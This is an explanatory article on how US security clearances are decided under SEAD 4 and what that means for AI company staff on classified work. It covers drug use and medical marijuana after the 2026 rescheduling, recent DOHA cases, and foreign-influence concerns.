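# US security clearance criteria and the AI and technology workforce

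## How a US clearance is decided, and which AI staff are screened

A US security clearance is an official finding, formally called eligibility, that a person may have access to classified information, meaning information whose release could damage national security. Civil servants, soldiers and the staff of private contractors all need one before they can do classified work. The government judges them all by the same thirteen guidelines, which cover matters such as debt, foreign relatives, drug use and the misuse of computers. *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out these criteria. ODNI's head sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch, and officials usually call the directive Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. Some companies that build advanced AI models now hold classified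 contracts, so part of their workforce goes through this process too.

The 2017 text of SEAD 4 is still in force. In May 2026 the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) that a change in the federal classification of marijuana had no practical effect on clearance holders. A month later, RAND's guide *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) still treated SEAD 4 as the standard for every agency. ODNI does not appear to have revised it since.

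### Who can hold a clearance

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor already approved for classified work, must sponsor them because a particular job requires access to classified information. A contractor also needs its own approval, commonly known as a facility clearance. Under the contractor security rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the responsible agency must determine that the company needs classified access to meet a legitimate government need before the company's employees can get access.

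An applicant must be a US citizen. Dual citizens qualify, and SEAD 4 does not require them to give up their other nationality or its passport. Non-citizens have one narrow route to access, the Limited Access Authorization. *Standards for access to classified information*, an older Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, let a designated authority grant one for compelling reasons, such as special expertise. An AI researcher might well have such expertise, but the authority has to find compelling reasons for each individual, so a company could hardly staff a research team this way.

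Clearances have three levels, based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is an additional designation that lets some Top Secret clearance holders see material kept in separate control systems. To see any of this information, an eligible person also needs a sponsor, a signed nondisclosure agreement, any required briefing and a need to know the specific information.

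### The questionnaire and the investigation

In a hypothetical case, a US citizen who works as an engineer at an AI company joins a contract that requires Secret access. Police had arrested the engineer for drunk driving three years earlier.

The engineer begins with a long questionnaire, the SF-86, which the government is replacing with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Filling it in is voluntary, but OPM, the federal personnel office, warns on the SF-86 that it cannot complete an investigation without full answers, and that withholding or falsifying information may lead to prosecution, loss of eligibility or removal from a job. The engineer may have to report the arrest even if a court later dismissed the charge. The government also expects applicants to answer in their own words, and Walsh and colleagues advise them to go to their employer's security office rather than use AI tools.

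*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a companion guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, sets out what happens next. The sponsoring agency checks the engineer's identity, citizenship, credit and police records. Some agencies then issue an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time, so that the engineer can start work. Failing to get one does not count against the engineer in the final decision. An investigator reviews the questionnaire, searches records and, depending on the level, interviews the engineer and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations across government.

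The investigator does not decide anything. The file goes to an adjudicator, a trained official who has usually never met the applicant.

### How the adjudicator weighs a life

SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines: (A) allegiance to the United States, (B) foreign influence, (C) foreign preference, (D) sexual behavior, (E) personal conduct, (F) financial considerations, (G) alcohol consumption, (H) drug involvement and substance misuse, (I) psychological conditions, (J) criminal conduct, (K) handling protected information, (L) outside activities, and (M) use of information technology.

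Each guideline states a security concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify a person and conditions that could mitigate the concern. Guideline L, for example, covers some behaviour that is quite ordinary among AI researchers. Its concern is that an outside job or activity might conflict with a person's security duties. One disqualifying condition is any service, paid or unpaid, with an organisation that analyses, discusses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A researcher who writes reports for an AI policy think tank at weekends could meet that condition as written. The concern is resolved if a security office reviews the work and finds no conflict, or if the researcher gives it up on being told that there is one. The adjudicator therefore still has to decide whether the concern remains after a disqualifying condition is met.

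The engineer's arrest raises concerns under both Guideline G, which covers alcohol, and Guideline J, which covers criminal conduct. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, gives driving under the influence as a typical alcohol concern. The mitigating facts it lists include that the incident was isolated or long ago, or that the person has since changed their habits. Under Guideline J, credible evidence of a crime counts even if a prosecutor never brought a charge.

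The adjudicator applies a single test. ODNI allows eligibility only where it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so one who remains undecided has to refuse. This is close to the reverse of a criminal trial. The government does not have to show that an engineer would ever mishandle a secret, or even that the engineer has a drinking problem.

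The weighing itself follows what ODNI calls the whole-person concept: the adjudicator considers all available, reliable information about the person, past and present, good and bad. Nine factors guide the assessment of any particular conduct:

- its nature, extent and seriousness;
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in;
- how often it happened and how recently;
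- the person's age and maturity at the time;
- how far participation was voluntary;
- rehabilitation or other lasting change in behaviour;
- motivation;
- the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress;
- the likelihood that it will continue or happen again.

The engineer's case probably depends on how recent the conduct was, whether the engineer has changed, and whether it has happened again. With one arrest, three years without another and a completed alcohol course, the engineer has a fairly good chance of clearance. A second arrest last spring would change that completely, and an otherwise excellent record would help much less than applicants tend to hope. Walsh and colleagues write that no single issue is automatically disqualifying. This is mostly right, but the main exception is the Bond Amendment's bar on current unlawful drug users. ODNI also allows an agency to refuse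 clearance on a single criterion, even without a recent incident or a pattern, and to stop investigating once it has reliable and significant adverse information.

Nearly all of the nine factors apply to something the applicant did. They help an adjudicator weigh an arrest or a lie, but they are much less useful under guidelines where the concern is a circumstance, such as a parent who lives in another country.

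Agencies apply the same criteria but judge risk in light of their own missions, so one may accept a fact about an applicant that another would not. Some also add a polygraph or a psychological examination. ODNI sets a few limits on this discretion. Adjudicators may not discriminate by race, religion, sex, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, and may not draw a negative inference solely because someone has had mental health counselling.

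### Answers between yes and no

If the information in a file is troubling but not serious enough to justify denial, the adjudicator may recommend approval with a warning that similar future incidents could lead to revocation. Our engineer, with one old arrest, could well receive such a warning.

If the information is serious enough for denial but the agency can manage the specific risk, the adjudicator may recommend approval with an exception. Appendix C of SEAD 4 defines the types of exception. A waiver covers substantial problems that would normally rule a person out, and an approving official may grant one only when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the security concerns. A condition covers problems that the applicant has partly but not fully mitigated, and adds measures such as closer monitoring, limits on access, regular financial statements or counselling. The engineer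 might get a clearance with conditions after a second arrest and a good start in treatment. A deviation marks a significant gap in the investigation rather than a concern about character. The gap can be six months or more of the last five years with no coverage, or a missing component such as the employment checks. The appendix also has a category for people whose reinvestigation is overdue, which should matter less for company staff now that DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) has ended periodic reinvestigations of contractors.

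DCSA uses the term "conditional eligibility" for clearances with conditions attached. An adjudicator grants it after seeing the whole file, whereas an interim clearance is a provisional permission while the investigation runs.

Because these provisions use the word "may," an applicant can argue for a warning or a condition but cannot demand one. ODNI states that the directive creates no right enforceable against the government. The agency records any exception alongside its decision in the government's clearance databases.

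### The Statement of Reasons and the hearing

If the adjudicator plans to refuse the clearance, the engineer receives a Statement of Reasons, a letter that sets out the concerns and invites an answer. Executive Order 12968 (1995) then guarantees a minimum of process. The general counsel of the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, lists the main protections in the *Legal Determination* (2026): a lawyer, timely access to the evidence behind the proposed decision, witnesses, and a personal appearance before an authority other than the one that investigated.

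Contractor employees' cases normally go to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which makes the clearance determinations for industry staff on Defense Department work (Department of Energy, *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, 2016). A DOHA judge hears the case and issues a written decision. DOHA publishes these decisions, which are the best public evidence of how the guidelines are applied to real people. The hearing matters more than any later appeal. In its own clearance cases, the Department of Energy doesn't allow new evidence on appeal, because a judge at a hearing can question the person and the witnesses about it. The department considered this consistent with other agencies' rules. An engineer with proof of two years' sobriety should therefore present it at the hearing.

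From October 2024, DCSA itself held personal appearances for service members and civilian employees. In February 2026 the general counsel, Earl Matthews, ruled that this was unlawful because DCSA was also the investigating body. He also found that DCSA had failed to respect the right to counsel and the right to present witnesses. He ordered DCSA to send all its cases to DOHA and voided the decisions it had based on its own hearings. The ruling has little direct effect on AI company employees, because contractor cases already went to DOHA.

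People have a right to a hearing when they are denied eligibility for a clearance, but that right is weaker when an agency only refuses access to a particular programme. Such a refusal could leave an engineer with a valid clearance but without the work that required it. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for 'Special Access Program' appeals* reported that the Air Force had stopped both in-person and online hearings for people refused access to its most tightly held programmes, though they can still appeal on paper. A lawyer who handles such cases told the newspaper that the change brought the Air Force closer to Army and Navy practice, and that employees are sometimes left guessing why they lost access.

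After a clearance is granted, the holder enters continuous vetting, an automated system that checks records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime and credit, among others. Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves and submit an updated questionnaire every five years. When something new turns up, ODNI tells adjudicators to consider whether the person reported it voluntarily, answered truthfully and sought help. Promptly reporting an arrest to the company's security office therefore counts considerably in an engineer's favour.

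### Which AI staff go through this

At an AI company, these criteria apply to the people who support classified government work. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job notice still on the company's site in September 2026, describes a post on the team that obtains the clearances, briefings and approvals employees need for classified programmes. OpenAI lists active Top Secret eligibility and current SCI access among the qualities of a good candidate. Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, a notice from August 2026, describes similar work on contracts with the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, and makes the same team responsible for the company's own facility clearances. The new employee would be only the second hire on the team, which suggests that Anthropic's programme was young. The notices do not show how many staff hold clearances, though OpenAI's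 mention of a "high-volume" queue of cases suggests more than a handful.

Most of the work of building an AI model requires no classified information, and a researcher who trains commercial models has no government sponsor, so no adjudicator reviews them. SEAD 4 also covers "sensitive positions", in which a person could seriously harm national security without seeing anything classified, but only if the position is within a government agency or supports one.

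Two colleagues at the same company can therefore face very different rules about similar arrest or conviction records. OpenAI's job notice says it will consider qualified applicants with such records, in line with California's fair-chance laws. If one of those applicants is hired and later moves to a classified contract, a government adjudicator reviews the record again, and any doubt counts against the employee.

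In June 2026 the government took a vague step towards screening the rest of the workforce. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better physical security for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum gives no further detail on vetting. It names no standard, doesn't mention clearances or SEAD 4, and puts no duty on any company. An agency could comply by checking names against its records, advising a company's own security staff or doing something closer to a full investigation. The officials had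 120 days, until early October, to develop the partnerships.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that this help would be particularly valuable for foreign employees. Their access to the newest models had come into question that same month, when the Commerce Department briefly required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. The ordinary clearance process could not help these employees because they are not citizens. The government would have to approve them one at a time through something like the Limited Access Authorization, or design a different kind of check.

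## Marijuana and other drugs

Drug use is the only subject in SEAD 4 on which Congress has left adjudicators no discretion, at least for applicants who still use drugs. The adjudicator must first determine whether federal law controls the substance. If it does, and the applicant currently uses it unlawfully, the adjudicator must deny the clearance. If the applicant has stopped, the adjudicator weighs the case as usual, and the result depends mostly on how long ago the applicant stopped and what they knew about the rules when they were using.

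State law causes much confusion about marijuana. Two contractor employees lost their clearance cases in 2025 and 2026 even though they had state medical marijuana cards, bought from licensed dispensaries and had told their employers.

### Which drugs count

ODNI takes its definition of a controlled substance from the Controlled Substances Act, the 1970 law that sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use under federal law. *Does Marijuana Reclassification Affect Me?*, by the clearance lawyer Chris Snowden, lists marijuana, heroin, LSD, psilocybin, MDMA and DMT as examples. It places ketamine, testosterone and anabolic steroids in Schedule III, where doctors can prescribe them. Guideline H covers all five schedules, but a drug's schedule determines whether there is any lawful way to take it.

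States cannot take a drug off this list. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia have removed some of their own criminal prohibitions on recreational marijuana, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), but recreational use is still a federal crime there. Recent administrations have made little effort to prosecute it, so an engineer in San Francisco can easily forget the federal law exists. An adjudicator can still treat an admission of use on the questionnaire as a security concern, even if the applicant was never prosecuted.

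ODNI's Guideline H also covers substances that are not on the federal list of controlled substances. Their use can raise a concern if they impair a person physically or mentally, or if a person uses them in a way their makers did not intend, such as by inhaling solvents. The Bond Amendment applies only to listed substances, but a legal intoxicant can still raise a concern under the guideline.

### The bar on current users

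The Bond Amendment, which became law in January 2008, forbids agency heads from granting or renewing a clearance for anyone who is "an unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict" (quoted in a marijuana case, Department of Defense, 2017). It expressly covers employees of federal contractors, so it applies to AI company staff on classified work. ODNI has extended it to sensitive positions as well.

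The amendment's other disqualifications are less strict. They cover people who have served a year or more in prison, left the armed forces under dishonourable conditions or been found mentally incompetent by a court. They apply only to people seeking access to the most tightly held information, such as SCI, and an agency can waive them in a deserving case. The drug rule applies at every level, and ODNI allows no waiver. A current user still receives the agency's usual review process, but can usefully argue only that the use has stopped or that it was lawful.

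ODNI defines "addict" and "controlled substance" for this purpose but not "unlawful user", and it doesn't say how many days must pass before drug use stops counting as current. Some cases are clear anyway. In one decided by the Department of Defense (2018), an applicant gave up marijuana shortly before his security interview, stayed off it for about a year, and started again a month or two before his hearing. He told the judge that he would keep using it even if that meant losing the clearance, and the judge called him a current, unlawful user.

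ClearanceJobs' *Use of THC Products for Back Pain Results in Clearance Denial* describes a long-standing clearance holder on Energy Department work who took products containing THC, the main intoxicant in marijuana, for back pain. Three months later he failed a random urine test. He said he intended to stop, but he was vague and contradictory about when he had last used THC, his wife still used it, and he brought no recent drug tests. The judge applied the Bond Amendment and refused to reinstate his clearance. Someone who has stopped should therefore be able to prove when they last used THC.

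### How Guideline H weighs past use

ODNI gives two reasons to worry about past drug use. Drugs may impair a person, and illegal drug use raises doubt about whether the person will follow laws and rules. For an engineer who ate a marijuana gummy two years ago, the impairment is long gone, so the remaining concern is whether the engineer will follow laws and rules.

The disqualifying conditions are easy to meet. One is "any substance misuse", so a single occasion is enough. Others are buying or possessing the drug, failing a drug test, being diagnosed with substance use disorder and not finishing a treatment programme. The two that do the most damage in practice are illegal use while holding a clearance or a sensitive position, and a stated intention to continue using. ODNI treats failure to commit "clearly and convincingly" to stopping as equivalent to stating that intention.

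An applicant can answer these concerns by arguing that the drug use was long ago, rare, or happened in circumstances unlikely to return. An applicant can also show a pattern of abstinence. ODNI suggests three kinds of evidence for this: keeping away from people who use drugs, avoiding the places where the use happened, and signing a statement in which the applicant promises to abstain and acknowledges that any further use is grounds for revocation. The signed statement has not persuaded judges on its own. Completing a treatment programme with a good prognosis also helps, though it is of little relevance to someone who never had a disorder.

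### The 2021 memo

In October 2014 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that state legalisation did not change the guidelines. A later director, Avril Haines, kept that position in a December 2021 memo but softened its effect, writing that past recreational marijuana use was relevant to a decision "but not determinative". She said adjudicators should consider how often the person used marijuana and whether they can show that future use is unlikely, for instance by signing an attestation. The career site ClearanceJobs, which first reported the memo, interpreted it as ending an informal expectation that people would stay off drugs for one to two years before applying, according to Government Executive's *Marijuana Use 'Remains Relevant, But Not Determinative' for Security Clearances*.

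Haines also encouraged agencies to tell prospective staff to stop using marijuana once vetting begins, which happens when they sign the SF-86. The signing date has become perhaps the most important date in a marijuana case. Someone who used every weekend until the month before signing has to explain a recent habit, but using once in the month after is usually worse because the person has ignored a known rule during vetting.

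DOHA's Appeal Board, which reviews the decisions of its judges, has addressed the memo. Administrative judge Harvey (2026) summarized the board's recent rulings in *ISCR Case No. 24-02303*. If a first-time applicant's marijuana use complied with state law, the judge must now explain why it still casts doubt on them. In April 2025 the board went further and observed that recreational use sometimes deserves "less, or even no negative inference on judgment". The board has been much less forgiving of people who used marijuana after learning that it mattered for a clearance.

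Haines also addressed cannabidiol (CBD), an issue that comes up with technology staff. CBD is a non-intoxicating compound sold in oils and sweets. It comes from hemp, which is not a controlled substance and which federal law defines as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent of the main form of THC. Haines did not forbid CBD, but ClearanceJobs summed up her advice as "buyer beware". That is sensible, because a mislabelled product with too much THC is legally marijuana and may show up in a urine test. Congress has rewritten the definition of hemp to count total THC, and the 30 October issue of Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the date when hemp products become illegal unless Congress intervenes. Gummies that a clearance holder already owns may then become a controlled substance.

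Haines also addressed investments in cannabis companies. She told adjudicators to presume that a person whose only stake in such a company is indirect, such as through a diversified mutual fund on a US exchange, did not knowingly invest in it, and to disregard the holding. The presumption does not cover direct investments, so an engineer who puts savings into a friend's dispensary, as people in technology sometimes do with friends' start-ups, would have to explain the decision.

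### Medical marijuana since April 2026

On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department announced that it was immediately moving marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and marijuana under a state medical licence, from Schedule I to Schedule III (*Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana*, 2026). It used its power to schedule drugs as treaties require, which let it skip the usual rulemaking. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, so the same plant can now fall under either schedule depending on the licence of the shop that sells it.

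Guideline H still applies because it defines controlled substances to include Schedule III as well as Schedule I drugs. Arnold & Porter concluded that clearance holders may not use medical marijuana, even where their state permits it.

That conclusion is open to dispute. The Bond Amendment bars an "unlawful user", and ODNI's Guideline H first mentions "illegal use". If a patient's use has become lawful under federal law, the statute would seem not to apply. The Congressional Research Service gives this reading some support. Under the April order, a state medical certification is enough for a dispensary to supply a patient if it names the patient and the practitioner and was signed and dated on the day of issue. The service's lawyers think the order therefore appears to let patients possess marijuana for medical use without an ordinary prescription.

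The federal firearms bureau, ATF, has moved in the same direction. Gun buyers must state on its form whether they are an "unlawful user" of marijuana, the same phrase used in the Bond Amendment. In May 2026 ATF published a draft under which state-licensed medical use would no longer be disqualifying, according to National Law Review's *Guns and Ganja*. This is the best precedent the patients have, but it is only a draft, and ATF has no authority over clearances.

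The Transportation Department took the opposite view that same month. National Law Review's *DOT Stance Firm* (2026) reports the department's position that a state card cannot excuse a failed test, because marijuana from a state dispensary is not an FDA-approved drug and so no doctor can prescribe it. This reasoning also weakens Snowden's suggestion, made before the order, that Schedule III status might allow clearance holders to use marijuana with a valid prescription. *Uncertainty Remains*, from Snowden's firm, Tully Legal, warned that most medical marijuana would remain a federal crime and a reason to refuse a clearance. The Transportation Department's argument does not settle the matter for clearances, because its testing rules explicitly require a prescription and the Bond Amendment does not.

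A patient may also struggle to know whether a dispensary qualifies. Dispensaries must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Zimmermann (2026), in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*, reported the first approvals at the end of October. In the same week, the DEA proposed to reject a Minneapolis dispensary because Minnesota lets one licensee serve both medical and recreational customers. According to Dickinson Wright's *DEA Guidance On Timely Applicants For Schedule III Medical Marijuana* (2026), the agency's reasoning would apply to any state with the same arrangement. The firm's example is Washington, where many AI and cloud engineers live. A patient in Seattle might hold a valid medical card, buy from a licensed shop and still not have bought Schedule III marijuana.

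Patients therefore have a reasonable argument against the automatic bar but a much weaker one against Guideline H as a whole. Even if their use is lawful, the guideline covers substances that impair people, an agency may have its own ban, and adjudicators must resolve doubt against the applicant. The argument is also untested, so anyone who relies on it now risks being denied a clearance or losing one.

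The wider question of whether all marijuana should move to Schedule III is still undecided. The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, and hearings opened on 29 June 2026. They were over by late August, when the DEA published the full transcript (Angell, 2026, *DEA Releases Full Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Transcript*). A Government Accountability Office report criticising how the agencies evaluate drugs then prolonged the argument. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported the last filings in early November, and the judge's recommendation is pending.

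The April order is being challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 November, opponents argued that the process behind it was unlawful and asked the court to reverse it (Reisman, 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*). The parties proposed 19 February 2027 for their final briefs (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 16 October 2026), so a ruling is some way off.

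Even moving all marijuana to Schedule III would change little for most technology workers, who have no medical card. According to the Congressional Research Service, recreational use of a Schedule III drug is still a federal crime, so recreational users would remain unlawful users.

### What judges decided in 2025 and 2026

The case of a 64-year-old man with Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis illustrates the medical problem most clearly. He had a state marijuana card and used a licensed dispensary, and his employer had excused a failed drug test because of his condition. Other treatments had damaged his kidneys, and his doctor strongly advised him not to stop using marijuana. He received an interim clearance in November 2024. He told the government on the form, in three interviews and in written answers that he used marijuana and intended to continue.

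In *ISCR Case No. 25-01325*, the judge, Dorsey (2026), expressed sympathy but refused the clearance. The man's candour could not help him because he was admitting that he would use marijuana in future. Guideline H was sufficient grounds for refusal without the Bond Amendment. Dorsey decided the case on 31 March 2026, about three weeks before the Justice Department's order, and noted that there was no evidence of any move to Schedule III. If the man applied again, he could now argue that his use was lawful, but he would still have to answer for a year of buying and using marijuana while he held a clearance and knew it was illegal.

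*ISCR Case No. 24-02334* (Hogan, 2025) concerned a 22-year-old shipyard worker. He too had a medical card and had declared his use, which he put at four or five evenings a week when he applied. When asked in January 2025 whether he meant to continue, he replied, "Unless specified I will continue." He seems to have been waiting for an instruction to stop, which he received in the Statement of Reasons two weeks later. He stopped on 1 February and signed a statement of intent in March.

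Hogan denied the clearance in July. The young man had gone less than six months without marijuana after years of regular use, and he lived with someone who still smoked it at home several times a week. He complained that nobody had warned him, but Hogan found no evidence in the record that he had asked.

The third applicant, a 48-year-old project manager who developed communications equipment for the military, had the most in common with an AI company's staff. He had several technical certifications and excellent references. He lived in Illinois, where adults may buy marijuana, and ate THC sweets about once a fortnight to unwind, "just like with a drink", according to the investigator's summary. On two questionnaires he answered "No" to the drug question and added that marijuana was legal in his state, although the question specifies federal law. His answers also raise a problem of candour,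 which falls under Guideline E.

He told the investigator in July 2024 that he had last used marijuana that May, more than a year after receiving his clearance. At the hearing he said he had last used it in 2022, but Harvey believed what he had told the investigator. By the time of the decision in January 2026, the man had a clean hair test, a signed pledge and, by Harvey's dating, about 20 months without marijuana, but Harvey still refused him a clearance.

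Harvey contrasted two Appeal Board rulings from April 2025, and they help to place the other cases.

| Applicant | Decided by | Time since last use | Used while cleared or after signing the form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with Crohn's disease | Dorsey, March 2026 | None: meant to continue | Yes | Refused |
| Shipyard worker, aged 22 | Hogan, July 2025 | Under six months | Yes | Refused |
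| Applicant in case 24-01001 | Appeal Board, April 2025 | One year | Yes, and after promising not to | Refusal upheld |
| Project manager | Harvey, January 2026 | About twenty months | Yes | Refused |
| Applicant in case 24-01005 | Appeal Board, April 2025 | Two years | No | Refusal reversed |

The Appeal Board has said repeatedly that it has no "bright line" for how long ago an applicant's last use must have been. The results in the table fit a threshold of about two years, but the factors in the fourth column explain them just as well. The project manager's last use was only a few months more recent than the successful applicant's. The larger difference is that the successful applicant had never used marijuana while holding a clearance, or after learning that federal law forbade it. His use was also legal under state law, and he had broken no promises. Five cases cannot separate the effect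 of time from the effect of behaviour, but I would not advise anyone to rely on the passage of time alone.

These cases are also a skewed sample. A contested case begins only after the government has proposed to refuse a clearance, so an applicant who smoked marijuana at university and stopped would not normally come before a judge. The decisions are good evidence of what drug use leads to refusal, but weaker evidence of what the government accepts.

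Hiring rules, unlike Guideline H, tend to set fixed periods without marijuana use. In 2021 the FBI cut the period it required of job applicants from three years to one. In February of that year the acting head of OPM told agencies that past marijuana use should not automatically disqualify people from federal jobs, and left clearances to ODNI. Meeting an agency's hiring rule does not bind the clearance adjudicator. An engineer at an AI company might be cleared less than a year after last using marijuana if the use was rare and ended before they filled out the clearance form, or refused after nearly two years if the use continued after that.

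### Psychedelics, ketamine and stimulants

There is less guidance on some other drugs used by technology workers than on marijuana, and it is less lenient. Haines's memo covers only marijuana, and the Appeal Board tells judges to take account of state-compliant marijuana use because it may differ from the use of other illegal drugs. An engineer who takes tiny doses of LSD or psilocybin every few days, hoping to concentrate better, may not feel intoxicated, but this still counts as frequent, recent and deliberate use of a Schedule I drug. Oregon licenses supervised psilocybin sessions, but that gives no more protection under federal law than a marijuana dispensary gave before April 2026.

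Using a drug in a country where it is legal can still raise a security concern. ODNI's Guideline E, on personal conduct, lists activity that is legal where it happens but illegal in the United States as an example of conduct that could expose a person to pressure. A psychedelic retreat in a country that permits it fits this description. The concern is blackmail, so a person who has told the investigator, their family and their colleagues about the trip has a reasonable answer under Guideline E, but they would still have to deal with Guideline H.

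Ketamine is a simpler case because it is a Schedule III drug, which doctors can lawfully prescribe. An employee who takes it for depression as prescribed is not using it illegally. It becomes a security concern when someone exceeds the prescribed dose or takes it without a prescription.

People may be most likely to overlook unprescribed stimulants. Adderall and similar amphetamines are in Schedule II, but a developer who borrows a colleague's pills to get through a product launch may not think of it as drug use. ODNI names the misuse of prescription drugs in the first sentence of Guideline H. The mitigating condition specific to prescription drugs covers abuse that followed a severe or prolonged illness for which a doctor had prescribed them. It would not apply to the developer, who would have to rely on the use being rare and long ago, and on having abstained since. The forms in the project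 manager's case asked about the previous seven years, so they could still cover a few pills that a recent graduate took at university.

It is hard to judge how many AI staff this affects, but it is probably more than a few. Federal health officials counted more than six million registered medical marijuana patients in 2023, according to a presidential order that Harvey quoted, and California and Washington, where much of the AI industry works, both allow recreational sales. Legal sales also make one kind of mitigation harder. ODNI wants applicants to avoid people who use drugs, and judges noted drug use by the shipyard worker's housemate and the Energy Department contractor's wife. In San Francisco, an applicant may find it harder to avoid marijuana users than to stop using marijuana.

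### Whether to relax the rule

Representatives Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Zachary Nunn, a Republican, introduced the CURE Act in September 2026. The bill would bar the government from denying people jobs or clearances because of past marijuana use and would offer relief to those already denied, according to *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell, 2026). Its main effect on clearances would be to replace Haines's "not determinative" standard with a firm prohibition on denials for past use. It would presumably not help current users.

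The practical argument for change is about recruitment. Larry Pfeiffer, a former chief of staff to a CIA director, told Government Executive that the present approach would become harder to sustain as more states liberalise their marijuana laws and more applicants turn out to be regular users. Charles Allen, who spent 51 years in intelligence, thought it essential to find ways to hire the "best and the brightest" who had used marijuana occasionally as undergraduates. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who represents intelligence staff, accused the agencies of preferring ideological purity to a diverse workforce.

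The argument for keeping the rule is that it tests whether people will follow rules that strike them as pointless, which clearance holders must often do with nobody watching. The test is fair even if marijuana is not very harmful, and it asks little of people, since the project manager only had to replace his marijuana sweets with a glass of wine. On this view, someone who keeps using the drug after signing the form has shown the government something useful about themselves.

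I find this argument persuasive for recreational use after signing, but much less so for use before it. Someone who bought an edible from a licensed shop in Illinois before thinking of classified work has shown little about how they treat security rules. The argument is weakest for the man with Crohn's disease, because stopping would have been very hard for him, and his refusal is better evidence about his illness than about his attitude to rules.

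Another weakness is that the guidelines treat marijuana more strictly than alcohol. Under Guideline G, ODNI is concerned with drunk driving, trouble at work, binge drinking and alcohol use disorder, but not with an ordinary glass of wine, whereas a single marijuana gummy raises a concern under Guideline H. The only reason for the difference is that marijuana is illegal under federal law, which the government has begun to change. If Congress fully legalised marijuana, ODNI could no longer argue that using it shows a disregard for rules, and would have to decide whether to treat it like alcohol.

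## Foreign family, friends and work contacts

Guideline B, on foreign influence, mostly concerns circumstances that an applicant can do little about, such as having parents who live in China. An adjudicator who believes the applicant is entirely loyal may still refuse a clearance, because a foreign government could put pressure on the parents. Guidelines C and L concern choices. Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers acts such as taking a job with a foreign government, and Guideline L, on outside activities, covers work for foreign organisations. Applicants can answer concerns under these two guidelines much more easily, often by giving up the activity.

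### What makes a foreign tie a concern

ODNI worries that a foreign tie may divide a person's allegiance, or may let someone manipulate or coerce the person into acting against US interests. Contact with a foreign relative, friend or professional associate, by any method including online chat, can be disqualifying only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, inducement, manipulation, pressure or coercion. A separate condition covers conflicts of interest, where the person might want to help someone abroad by handing over information or technology. ODNI also lists substantial property or business interests abroad, failure to report a foreign association, and sharing a home with anyone, of any citizenship, if that creates a heightened risk.

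DOHA judges define a heightened risk as one greater than the normal risk of having a relative who lives under a foreign government. This threshold is easy to meet. The government needs only "substantial evidence" of the tie, which can be less than a preponderance of the evidence, and applicants have usually provided it themselves by listing their relatives on the clearance form. The burden then shifts to the applicant.

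Applicants rely most on two of the six mitigating conditions. One is having "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties" in the United States, strong enough that the applicant would resolve any conflict in its favour. The other is that the contact is so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk. The remaining four are that the relationship or the country is unlikely to force the applicant to choose between foreign and US interests, that the contact is official business, that the applicant reported it promptly, and that a foreign asset is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

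Family members rarely count as casual contacts. Judges presume that applicants feel affection for their own immediate family and their spouse's, and it is up to the applicant to rebut this. The Appeal Board has treated contact every two or three months as frequent. In an older case, it declined to treat conversations every four or five months with siblings in Iran as casual.

### How a judge decides that a country is a risk

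Government lawyers establish a country's risk by asking the judge to take "administrative notice" of facts about it, which means accepting them without witnesses because they are well known or come from government reports. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, copied most of the government's request on China into the decision. The copied text covers China's military build-up, cyber operations, use of exit bans to stop people leaving and detention of Uyghurs.

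Several of these facts are directly relevant to AI staff. China has made AI and semiconductors priorities, recruits foreign talent and steals intellectual property. It almost certainly has a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. About 80 percent of federal economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

None of this measures how often China has put pressure on an American employee through a parent. The 80 percent figure shows who stood to gain from the spying that prosecutors charged, and an applicant's own risk could still be very small. Judges infer the risk from whether the foreign government is authoritarian, ignores the rule of law or collects intelligence against the United States, and from whether a relative depends on it. The Appeal Board regards a country as hostile if its policies "consistently threaten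 U.S. national security", even without military conflict. An applicant with relatives in such a country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion.

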